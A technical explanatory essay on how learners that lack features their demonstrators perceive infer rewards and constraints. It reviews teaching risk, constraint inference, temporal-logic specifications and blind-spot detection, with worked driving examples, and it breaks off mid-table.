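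A sensor that mixes progress and ice can have a higher or lower teaching risk than one that registers only progress. If it reports progress plus ice, the risk is 0.99, since a high reading may mean more progress or more ice. If it reports progress minus ice, the risk is only 0.14, because the reading is nearly proportional to the true reward. Teaching risk also depends on how harmful ice is, which behaviour cloning ignores. If ice were ten times as harmful, the risk for the learner that registers only progress would rise from 0.8 to 0.997.

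### What the bound guarantees

Haug and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the learner's true reward can be from the demonstrator's. If the two policies' feature totals differ by less than ε in the learner's readings, their true rewards differ by less than

ε/σ + ρ × D

- ε measures how well the learner has copied the demonstrator, as far as it can tell.
- σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a change in the directions it preserves. If a sensor reports a tenth of the true progress, σ is 0.1, and an error of 0.1 in the reading can hide a whole unit of progress.
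- ρ is the teaching risk.
- D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies.

The proof splits the difference between the two policies' totals into a part the learner registers and a part it doesn't. The first part is shorter than ε/σ, and it changes the reward by no more than its length because w has length 1. The second part is at most D long, and it changes the reward by at most ρ times its length.

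More demonstrations can shrink only the first term. In the ice example, the learner's match is already perfect, so ε can be arbitrarily small. But if policies on that road can differ by up to 20 units, the bound still allows a loss of 16, compared with the actual loss of 4.

D is finite because the model has a finite number of states and discounts the future. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a case without such a limit. Their robot maximises a reward that omits some of the things a person values, and all of those things depend on the same resources. Under fairly general conditions, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if the omitted things can fall far enough. A finite bound offers little reassurance if D is large enough to include a disaster.

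Missing features also affect how the learner judges the demonstrator. A detour around ice looks like wasted time to a learner that registers only progress. Haug and colleagues prove that if the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary and ρ is above zero, the best policy under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. With finitely many states and actions, the set has corners, so there are exceptions, for example when the fastest road is also free of ice.

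A low teaching risk ρ limits this problem. Under at least one reward that the learner can represent, the policy that is best for the true reward scores at most D × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²) below the optimum, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The term ρ/√(1 − ρ²) is about 0.1 when the risk is 0.1 and 1.33 when it is 0.8, and it grows without limit as the risk approaches 1.

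### Five cells in a row

Demonstrating the best behaviour isn't always the safest way to teach such a learner. Haug and colleagues show this with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling). The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. That cell's reward is zero, so the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible.

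The best policy goes to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. A policy that goes to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two cells averages −0.75. Both spend the same amount of time in the middle cell, so the learner can't tell them apart and may pick either.

Now suppose the demonstrator goes to the middle and alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, earning only 0.25 per step. Among policies that always take the same action in a given cell, the only other one that looks the same to the learner alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, and earns −0.25. The lower-earning demonstration therefore improves the worst case from −0.75 to −0.25.

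If the learner is equally likely to pick either matching policy, its expected reward is zero whichever demonstration it receives. The modest demonstration is therefore better only if avoiding the worst outcome matters more than reaching the best one, as it often does in safety.

### Choosing which feature to teach next

Demonstrations can't reduce the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues also let the demonstrator change A by teaching features, each of which adds a row to the matrix. Teaching a feature could mean installing a sensor on a car or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. If any feature were allowed, the demonstrator could teach w itself and bring the risk to zero at once, but that would amount to telling the learner the true reward. The model therefore allows only features from a fixed list, which might reflect the sensors that are available and affordable.

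In each round of their algorithm, TRGreedy, the demonstrator teaches whichever feature on the list lowers the teaching risk most. The learner then retrains to match the demonstrations with its enlarged set of features. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for progress, −0.64 for ice and −0.48 for potholes, and the learner registers only progress. Its risk is √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. Teaching it about potholes would lower the risk to 0.64, and teaching it about ice would lower it to 0.48, so the demonstrator teaches ice first.

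The experiments used square grids divided into blocks of four cells, with one feature for each block. In the first experiment, the grid had 100 blocks, and learners with random matrices tried to match an optimal demonstration. Their performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even at fairly high risk, so the bound is usually pessimistic. High risk did less harm when future rewards counted for more, because a learner then needed to know about only one good place, even if it was far away.

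Another grid had 25 blocks, including two with high rewards and two with obstacles that carried large penalties. In 100 runs from random starting matrices, TRGreedy usually taught one of those four blocks first. It treats a large penalty like a large reward because the sign of a weight doesn't affect the teaching risk.

Haug and colleagues also compared TRGreedy with two alternatives, on 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each. TRGreedy did much better than teaching features at random. The other alternative simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature, then taught the one that gave the best result. It did slightly better than TRGreedy but took far longer. It also requires knowing how the learner learns, whereas TRGreedy needs only w and the directions that A sends to zero. All these scores measure total reward, so they don't show how often the learners ran into obstacles.

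### Demonstrating for a learner with its own constraints

A learner may perceive every relevant feature and still be unable or unwilling to do what the demonstrator does. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the earlier paper, gives the example of a driver who demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route to a car that prefers motorways for safety. In its simplest model, the learner considers only the policies its constraints allow and picks the one whose feature totals are closest to the demonstrator's.

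The closest policy can be a bad one. Suppose stars are worth 1 each and pluses 0.9, and an agent can collect 10 objects in all. The demonstrator collects 10 stars, but the learner has to keep away from something near the stars and can collect only one. The closest it can get to "10 stars, no pluses" is "1 star, no pluses", which earns 1. If the demonstrator had collected 1 star and 9 pluses instead, the learner could have copied that exactly and earned 9.1. (The numbers are invented, but the paper's own example has the same form.)

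Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on random 10 × 10 grids with learners that preferred to avoid certain cells. The learners could violate these preferences but incurred a penalty for doing so. In the tests below, that penalty was twice as high as the one for failing to match the demonstration. The table shows the learners' average reward.

| Preference features | Demonstrator ignores preferences | Demonstrator allows for them |
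|---|---|---|
| None | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Two | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Four | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Five | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Six | 0.00 | 1.30 |

With two preference features, the learner could still have collected plenty of valuable objects, but it never learned from the ordinary demonstrations that these objects were worth collecting. When the learners weighted matching the demonstration ten times as heavily as their preferences, both kinds of demonstrator did about equally well. Demonstrations that allow for preferences can even do worse than ordinary ones. In one setting, a learner with no preferences earned 0.93 from them and 5.67 from ordinary demonstrations, possibly because the search for good demonstrations got stuck on a poor solution.

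If the demonstrator doesn't know the learner's constraints, it can discover them by watching how the learner responds. In one of the paper's two methods, each response rules out some of the feature totals that had seemed possible for the learner, and the demonstrator then shows the best policy that remains. When the learner matches a demonstration to within ε, its reward is within ε of the best its constraints allow. The other method repeatedly demonstrates something a little better than what the learner just did. In the tests, both methods did nearly as well as a demonstrator that knew the constraints from the start, and better than a cautious one that assumed the learner had all the constraints in the table's last row.

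The source of the car's constraints matters for safety. If the car avoids a road because its brakes are weak, the demonstrator should adapt, but adapting to a constraint that comes from a mistaken belief leaves the mistake in place.

### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

Ice is most dangerous at high speed. A weighted sum of speed and ice can't express this, because it gives ice the same penalty at any speed. Engineers can add the product of speed and ice as a third feature, but the teaching risk then counts that product as missing for a learner that registers only speed and ice. A neural network could easily compute the product from those two features, so the teaching risk may be too pessimistic for learners that use one.

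Later work has relaxed part of this assumption. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches a missing feature by guiding the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. The robot learns the feature from its raw readings, so the feature can be a complicated function of them. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this to several features, taught one at a time before the robot learns the reward that combines them. Neither method can teach a robot about ice if nothing in its readings depends on ice. Weighted sums remain common. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both use them, with a list of candidate features given in advance.

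Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose a different measure of mismatch. It is based on how closely a linear transformation of the robot's features can reproduce the person's, minus a penalty for each dimension the robot uses. Computing it doesn't require the reward weights, but it can't distinguish a missing feature that matters a great deal from one that hardly matters if both vary equally. Teaching risk can, which makes it more useful when engineers can add only one more sensor.

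### Not knowing the learner's features or the true weights

To calculate the teaching risk, the demonstrator must know which features the learner lacks. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, simulated demonstrators that didn't know this while they taught a learner to sort objects into bins. Without feedback, they greatly overestimated how well a learner with a missing feature was doing. When the learner indicated which bin it expected next, demonstrators that considered several possible feature sets could identify the missing feature. The learner still couldn't learn the task, but the demonstrators could tell that more examples wouldn't help. The simulation assumed that the learner's real feature set was among those the demonstrators considered.

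The true weights are a bigger problem. In a published NeurIPS review of the teaching-risk paper (2018), a reviewer pointed out that people use inverse reinforcement learning because they don't know the weights, and asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice. A rough idea of the weights can be enough for a warning. If avoiding ice matters at least as much as making progress, and these are the only two features, a learner that registers only progress has a teaching risk of at least 0.71. But this works only for hazards that someone has already included as features.

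Even a teaching risk of zero doesn't ensure that the learner infers the right weights. If the icy roads in the demonstrations are also always the slow ones, a driver who avoids ice takes the same routes as one who only wants to save time. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback. They address this by choosing several environments that rule out different weights, which led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly.

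Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much is missing from recordings without knowing the weights, by assuming that the demonstrator acted almost optimally. Their method first infers the best single reward from the recorded observations. It then holds that reward fixed and finds the smallest adjustments to it in each recording that would make the demonstrator's actions look right. Large adjustments suggest that the demonstrator was responding to something unrecorded.

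As expected, the estimates rose when the researchers deliberately hid more information. In a simulated navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact guided the demonstrator and 2.7 when two independent facts did. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition. On real intensive-care records, it was 5.63 when the method had every recorded feature and 13.66 when it had only the time.

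The remaining 5.63 may reflect things that clinicians noticed at the bedside but nobody wrote down. It may also reflect inconsistent or mistaken decisions, which the method counts as missing information because it assumes near-optimal behaviour. The size of the adjustment indicates how much unrecorded information would explain the clinicians' choices, but not how much harm a learner would do without it, so it isn't a teaching risk.

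## What constraint inference recovers when features are missing

Teaching risk applies to learners that infer the whole reward, whereas constraint inference takes the goal as known and infers only what the demonstrator refused to do while pursuing it. This suits tasks where engineers know the goal but would struggle to list every danger. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whatever its current job, which is so obvious that people may forget to mention it. A constraint is also stricter than a penalty. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) argue that a self-driving car must avoid collisions altogether, not trade them off against other objectives.

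Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the procedure with an agent that has to cross a grid:

1. The learner plans the best route under the rules it already has, which at first means going straight to the goal.
2. It compares this route with the demonstrator's, which goes around something.
3. It forbids a region that its own route crosses and the demonstrator's doesn't.
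4. It plans again under the new rule, and repeats the process until its route resembles the demonstrator's.

Step 3 is the difficult one because a detour suggests that something on the direct route was off limits, but not which part of it. Forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do would explain any recording perfectly, but then the learner could do nothing new.

### Choosing the constraint that best explains the detours

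Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that the demonstrator usually picks good routes but sometimes picks worse ones:

P(route) = exp(β R(route)) / Z

Here R is the route's total reward, and β is the demonstrator's rationality, or how consistently it prefers routes with higher reward. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

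A new constraint removes routes from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. If the removed routes had total probability p, the probability of N independent demonstrations rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any route the demonstrator took.

Suppose the reward is −1 for taking a short road and −2 for taking a long road, and β is 1. Without a constraint, the demonstrator would take the short road 73% of the time. The probability that it takes the long road ten times in a row is about two in a million without a constraint, and 1 if the short road is off limits.

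To avoid forbidding everything, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each on a state, action or feature, and stop when the next one would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. In a test on a 9 × 9 grid, the method produced fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations. It missed a real constraint on an action that took the agent away from the goal, because the agent would hardly ever have chosen that action anyway.

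Another analysis used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method first learned a reward for ordinary walking from people crossing the empty space, then inferred constraints from the detours. It correctly identified the obstacle in the middle, but also marked three free places as forbidden.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extend the method to actions with random outcomes. Their version also estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates.

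### Constraint inference as a game

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two programs. One proposes constraints that the learner breaks more often than the demonstrator does. The other trains the learner to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint more than the demonstrator does. In symbols, the game is

max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_D, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

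J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, r is the known reward, c is the proposed constraint's cost and λ is the weight on that cost.

Kim and colleagues prove that some constraint found during training yields a learner that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. Over T steps, this learner breaks the true constraint by at most ε̄T more than the demonstrator does, and ε̄ shrinks towards zero with training. For this result to hold, the first program must be able to propose the true constraint, but the method doesn't have to find it.

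In tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit or on one side of a line. The method recovered both constraints, partly because the researchers had restricted it to linear functions of the robot's velocity or position. A maze was harder. With demonstrations of only one task, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the maze's ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, it recovered most of the real walls, because a place that looks forbidden in one task often lies on the demonstrator's route in another.

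### Cells that must be unsafe

Chou and colleagues look for states that are unsafe under every explanation of the data. They divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The data then impose two conditions:

- every cell that a demonstration visits has O(z) = 0
- every possible route that is cheaper than the demonstrated one contains at least one cell with O(z) = 1.

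The second condition assumes that the demonstrator would have taken the more efficient route if it had been safe. The method tests a cell by assuming the cell is safe and checking whether any assignment of values still meets both conditions. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

A 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe regions. After four demonstrations, 256 regions were compatible with the first condition and only three with both. More demonstrations could not have distinguished these three, because no better route passed through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

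The method is only guaranteed to recover the outer layer of an unsafe region. If the agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, this layer is Δx thick. Any route to the interior has to cross the layer, so the demonstrator's refusal to take that route doesn't show whether the interior is unsafe too. Knowing the layer is enough to keep out a learner that also moves at most Δx per step, but a learner that can jump further might land inside.

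Recovering a constraint exactly takes more prior knowledge. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show that engineers can do this for linear constraints if they know how many there are and when the demonstrator was at the limit. For a straight wall on a flat floor, two different points where the demonstrator touched the wall are enough to locate it.

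### A fork with an unseen hazard

All of these methods assume that the recorded state includes whatever the constraint depends on. In an invented example where it doesn't, a short road costs 1 and a long road costs 2. On 30% of days, a hazard the learner can't observe blocks the short road, so the demonstrator takes the long one. On other days, the demonstrator takes the short road.

A learner that looks for hard constraints finds that the demonstrator used the short road on 70 of 100 days without harm. Scobee and Sastry's method can't forbid a road that appears in the demonstrations, so it infers no constraint. The basic version of Chou and colleagues' method has no solution, because the clear days require every part of the short road to be safe, while the detours require some part of it to be unsafe.

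The contradiction would be a useful warning, but an engineer might attribute it to imperfect driving. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrators whose routes cost up to 1 + δ times the best possible by counting a route as unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstrated route's cost divided by 1 + δ. To allow for a driver who takes a route costing 2 when one costing 1 is available, δ must be 1. The method then counts only routes costing less than 2/2 = 1 as unsafe. The short road costs exactly 1, so the method certifies it as safe and the warning disappears.

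A learner that assumes noisy rationality explains the detours as mistakes. It chooses β so that the predicted ratio of short to long trips matches the data:

exp(β × (2 − 1)) = 70/30, so β = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The learner infers that the driver prefers the short road but often chooses badly. Benac and colleagues describe the same error in medicine. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the data don't include blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better for everyone and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong.

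Neither of these learners has a reason to take the long road. If they plan the best route, they take the short road every day and meet the hazard on 30% of days. A learner that also imitates the driver's supposed mistakes takes the short road on a random 70% of days and meets the hazard on 0.7 × 30% = 21% of days.

Kim and colleagues' single-task game would give the same 21%. It can produce a constraint against the short road, but it lets the learner break this constraint as often as the demonstrator did, on 70% of days. The multi-task version is limited to constraints that the demonstrators satisfy, so it wouldn't forbid the short road at all. The guarantee doesn't help because the learner's features can't express the true constraint, "don't take the short road when the hazard is there".

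| | Days on the short road | Days meeting the hazard | Average driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 70%, all clear | 0% | 1.3 |
| Learner with hard constraints | 100% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Learner assuming noisy rationality, planning the best route | 100% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Learner copying the noisy choices, or playing the single-task game | 70%, at random | 21% | 1.3 |
| Always taking the long road | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |

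If an engineer looks only at the known driving costs, the most dangerous learners appear to outperform the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues mention a more cautious approach that treats all undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe, but it wouldn't help either, because the demonstrator used the short road.

A learner told that the detours were deliberate still can't determine which road is better for it. Let H be the penalty for meeting the hazard. On a blocked day, the demonstrator knows that the short road has a total penalty of 1 + H, so a detour with a penalty of 2 makes sense whenever H is greater than 1. For a learner that can't observe the hazard, the short road has an average penalty of 1 + 0.3H, so the long road is better only if H is greater than about 3.3. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether H is 2 or 2,000, because the demonstrator would make the same detours in both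 cases.

### Constraints on the wrong colour or the wrong place

If the learner can observe something that accompanies the hazard, the inferred constraint may forbid that instead. Suppose the hazard is ice, and frost makes the short road look pale on 25 of the 30 icy days and on none of the clear ones. The demonstrator never drives on a pale road, and a rule against doing so explains most of the detours, so a hard-constraint method can adopt that rule. The learner then drives on ice on 5% of days instead of 30%.

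The rule is useful while frost and ice occur together, but it depends on the road's colour rather than the ice. If the council resurfaces the road in pale concrete, the learner will make the detour all year. If ice starts to form without frost, the learner will again meet ice on 30% of days. This is causal confusion again, as with the brake light on the dashboard. Scobee and Sastry's method also can't learn the rule if the demonstrator drives even once on a pale but ice-free road, because the method only infers constraints that every demonstration respects.

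The opposite problem arises if the hazard is present throughout the recording. Suppose roadworks close the short road for the month when engineers collect the data. Every demonstration takes the long road, so the learner forbids the short one. If it can't observe roadworks, it ties the constraint to the road itself and keeps making the detour after the road reopens. A learner that copies a path around an obstacle it can't sense makes the same error, but constraint inference can turn the detour into an explicit rule, which the learner then applies to other journeys.

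Scobee and Sastry's analysis of the volunteers' detours could have gone wrong in this way. They gave the method only position as a feature, so it could learn only which squares of the floor to avoid. If someone had moved the obstacle afterwards, the constraints would still have covered its old location. The obstacle might also have ended up on squares that the volunteers had crossed, which the method treats as safe. A learner following the outdated constraints may therefore hit the obstacle, as well as make unnecessary detours.

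Constraints with a numerical limit have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the safe distance between cars depends on weather, speed and traffic. Suppose careful drivers leave at least 20 metres on dry roads and 40 metres on wet ones, but the data don't include the weather. A hard minimum that every demonstration meets can't be above 20 metres, so the learner will treat 20 metres as safe even in the rain. A soft constraint, which limits the average instead of each case, might produce a distance between 20 and 40 metres, which is still too short for wet roads.

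### Learning where it is too late

Constraint inference doesn't necessarily recover the hazard itself, even when nothing is missing from the data. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains states where failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains states from which failure is inevitable, such as a car one metre from the tree at full speed.

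Constraint inference provably recovers the backward reachable tube, which is the failure set plus every state from which failure is inevitable. A successful demonstrator never enters the failure set, so it never enters the rest of the tube, and forbidding the whole tube rules out nothing it would do. The best policies are therefore the same whether the rule is "don't hit the tree" or "don't get into a position where you will hit the tree", and a learner can't tell the two rules apart from demonstrations of those policies.

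The second part of the proof explains why the method picks the tube. It compares the demonstrator with an unconstrained learner that explores widely enough to visit every state. The classifier that best separates their states gives each state s the score

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_D(s))

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_D(s) are how often the learner and the demonstrator visit s. The proof assumes that the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. The score is then infinite inside the tube, where ρ_D is zero, and finite everywhere else. Demonstrations of many different tasks make this assumption more realistic, because together they cover more of the safe states.

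The same formula explains why the method misses the constraint at the fork. The learner can't distinguish a blocked short road from a clear one, so its record includes many visits by the demonstrator to "the short road". The road's score is therefore finite, so the method doesn't forbid it.

The tube depends on what the demonstrator's vehicle can do. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car with strong brakes (8 m/s²) needs 25 metres and one with weak brakes (4 m/s²) needs 50. If the car can brake but not steer, demonstrations from the one with weak brakes produce a constraint that forbids that speed within 50 metres of the tree, even though the tree is in the same place for both cars.

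Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. Both cars faced disturbances that pushed them off course. The more agile car could change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, and the other by up to 0.7. The researchers ran Kim and colleagues' method on demonstrations of about 200 start-goal pairs for each car, then compared the results with tubes that a standard numerical solver had computed from the known obstacle.

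The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The agile car's constraint nearly matched the obstacle, while the other car's was clearly larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They also suggest that earlier researchers often mistook the learned constraint for the failure set because they tested agile systems, for which the two are nearly the same.

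A constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle makes an agile one too cautious, because the agile vehicle avoids states it could still escape. A clumsy learner can use an agile demonstrator's constraint if it plans ahead with a correct model of its own movements. If its brakes are weak, it will then start slowing down 50 metres from the tree, even though the constraint forbids full speed only within 25 metres. But if the learner treats every permitted state as safe, it may still be at full speed 30 metres from the tree, too close to stop.

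Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations from several vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. This would bring the result closer to the failure set. For the two cars above, it would give the strong car's 25-metre limit rather than the position of the tree, so the method needs at least one very agile vehicle. It would also be risky when features are missing. If the short road happened to be clear whenever one vehicle used it, that vehicle's data would produce no constraint there, and the combined rule would permit the road for every vehicle.

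Qadri and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows what state it is in. If its eyesight is limited, the states it avoids probably depend on what it can perceive in time as well as on how fast it can stop. They neither prove nor test this, but I infer it from their result. Suppose a driver in fog can see 25 metres ahead and has the strong brakes. The driver can stop within that distance only at speeds up to 20 metres per second, so the limit inferred from careful demonstrations would be roughly that speed. A learner with the same brakes whose camera sees only 9 metres ahead would have to stay below 12 metres per second. If it copied the driver's limit, it could not stop in time for an obstacle that it first saw 9 metres away.

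### Giving the learner a task specification

If demonstrations can't convey a constraint, engineers can state it directly. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) combines demonstrations with a task specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. Temporal logic can express rules such as "never enter a bad state" or "visit these places in this order", which are hard to write as a reward for individual states.

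Their method looks for a reward and a policy. The policy may depend only on the learner's observations, must satisfy the specification with at least a chosen probability, and should have feature totals close to the demonstrator's. Matching those totals is a goal, not a strict requirement, because a learner with less information may be unable to match them exactly. Among the policies that remain, the method selects the most random one, to avoid assuming more about the demonstrator than the data support.

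One test used a maze with 14 cells. The learner sensed only the walls around its current cell, so six of the corridor cells looked identical to it. It also slipped on 10% of its moves. The specification was to avoid two bad cells with a probability of at least 0.9. One demonstrator knew its exact position, while another had the learner's limited senses and some memory.

The two demonstrators earned similar rewards, 48.22 and 47.83, but learners without memory or a specification earned 57% less when they learned from the fully informed demonstrator than from the other one. With ten memory states, the gap shrank to 18%. With a specification, the choice of demonstrator made hardly any difference. Djeumou and colleagues report similar patterns in their other test worlds.

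The safety knowledge here came from the engineers, who had marked the bad cells in the model. Even the learners without a specification had a feature for those cells, so having the right features wasn't enough when the demonstrator knew more than the learner about its own location. A specification can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), which develops the same approach for larger problems, claims only that specifications partially make up for the difference in information.

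A specification also needs a model of how likely the hazard is. At the fork, the rule "don't meet the hazard" is useful only if the learner knows that the short road is blocked on 30% of days. If the rule must hold with probability 0.9, the learner could still take the short road on a third of all days, since 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. Choosing the threshold is therefore a safety decision, and the demonstrations don't help engineers make it.

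### Finding out that a constraint is missing

There seems to be little work from 2025 or 2026 on inferring constraints when the demonstrator responds to something the learner can't observe, although research on constraint inference remains active. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), for example, learns collision constraints for a simulated quadcopter and a simulated swimmer. Liu and colleagues' survey classifies 18 methods by properties such as randomness in the environment, how much of the environment the demonstrations cover, and the number of agents, but not by differences in what the demonstrator and learner perceive.

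The closest recent work deals with policies or rewards rather than constraints. Shao and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's policy generally can't be identified when features are missing, unless further assumptions are made. Benac and colleagues' method estimates how much information is missing and can also indicate where. In one of their simulated tasks, the demonstrator turned left or right at a central area depending on a hidden fact. Standard inverse reinforcement learning predicted nearly all actions elsewhere but only 67.9% of those in the central area. When their method could adjust the reward separately for each recording, accuracy there rose to 99.6%, with the adjustments concentrated around that area.

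Engineers could look for patterns in a demonstrator's detours before accepting that they are mistakes. Careless drivers would probably make mistakes throughout the route, while drivers responding to an unseen hazard would depart from the expected route mainly at the fork. Comparing two drivers on the same days would be more informative. If each independently takes the long road by mistake on a random 30% of days, both will take it on about 9% of days. If both are avoiding the same hazard, they will take it together on 30% of days. This comparison can't identify the hazard, but it can stop the learner from certifying the short road as safe.

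## Finding hazards that people see and the learner cannot represent

Besides comparing drivers, we can find out that an unseen hazard exists by having someone with better information judge the learner's own actions. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, it confidently keeps driving when an ambulance is close by, because streets with and without an ambulance look the same to it, and more practice in the simulator can't change that.

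Correcting the policy doesn't solve the problem either because, as with the deaf car, situations that look the same to the learner can require different actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model to predict where the policy can't be trusted, so that the car can ask for help there.

They call such places blind spots. Let x be a state as the learner sees it and π_L(x) the learner's action there. A(s, a) is 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real state s, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then x is a blind spot if

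A(s, π_L(x)) = 1 for at least one real state s that looks like x

This definition depends on what the learner does as well as what it perceives. At the blind corner, a learner that always brakes has no blind spot, even though it knows nothing about the hazards, while one that never brakes has a blind spot at every corner. The definition also doesn't account for how often the hazard occurs, so a hazard at one corner in a million counts as much as a hazard at one in twenty.

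### Why safe labels prove so little

If a reliable judge finds the learner's action in a state unacceptable even once, that state is a blind spot. Repeated acceptable actions cannot prove that it isn't one, because the next situation that looks the same to the learner may contain an ambulance.

Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of the situations that look alike to the learner. The chance of missing it in n independent situations is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299, so an engineer needs 299 labels for a 95% chance of finding the hazard at least once. A hazard present in 5% of situations requires 59 labels, and one present in 0.01% requires 29,956.

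These numbers apply to a single state as the learner sees it. A car that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of street would need 299 labels for each kind. The labels must also come from separate encounters, since 100 video frames of the same empty street provide little more evidence than one.

Demonstrations add a second kind of error. If the demonstrator performs the task without judging the learner's actions, the learner can only check whether it would have done the same. A driver might pass a parked van with a metre to spare where a self-driving car would leave a metre and a half, but both actions are safe. A learner that treats every such difference as a blind spot will ask for help far too often.

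### From labels to a request for help

The method has five steps:

1. The demonstrator performs the task or judges the learner's actions, and the learner stores each label with the state as it saw it.
2. An algorithm estimates how unreliable the labels are and combines all the labels for each state into one verdict.
3. A classifier learns to predict blind spots from the features the learner does have, so that it can also assess states without labels. The training repeats the blind-spot examples until they are as common as the safe ones, because otherwise the classifier could do well by calling everything safe.
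4. The engineers set the threshold for a warning on data they held back, so that the share of states it flags matches the share of blind spots in the training data.
5. In use, the learner follows its own policy but asks the demonstrator what to do in any flagged state.

Step 2 uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which first averages the labels for each state to get a rough estimate of whether it is a blind spot. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate how common blind spots are and how often each kind of state receives a misleading label. It then uses those rates to revise the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

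An invented example shows what the algorithm does with safe labels. Suppose 10% of states are blind spots, and 20% of the labels in a blind spot are "unacceptable". If the judge never objects to an action in a safe state, the probability that a state with n safe labels and no others is a blind spot is

0.1 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9)

This probability is 3.5% after five safe labels and 0.13% after 20. But the 20% is an average over all blind spots. If a particular blind spot hides a hazard only 1% of the time, 0.99 replaces 0.8 in the formula, and the probability after 20 safe labels is still 8.3%. The algorithm is therefore likely to declare a state safe too early when the hazard there is unusually rare.

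### Demonstrations keep away from the danger

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games, using a program with full information as the demonstrator. In Catcher, the learner moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. After training, the researchers added bad fruit, which falls only on the right half of the screen. The learner loses 100 points if the paddle is directly under a bad fruit, but it can't tell the two kinds of fruit apart. In FlappyBird, the learner steers a bird between pipes and has learned to fly high. Some pipes are now copper, and the learner loses 100 points for flying high near them because of the wind, but it can't detect what a pipe is made of.

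The researchers compared a strict judge, who accepts only the best action, with a lenient one, who objects only to more serious mistakes. The lenient judge seems closer to a safety supervisor. The table shows how well the classifier identified blind spots among Catcher states that the feedback had not covered. An F1 score of 1 means the classifier found every blind spot with no false alarms.

| Feedback | F1, strict judge | F1, lenient judge |
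|---|---|---|
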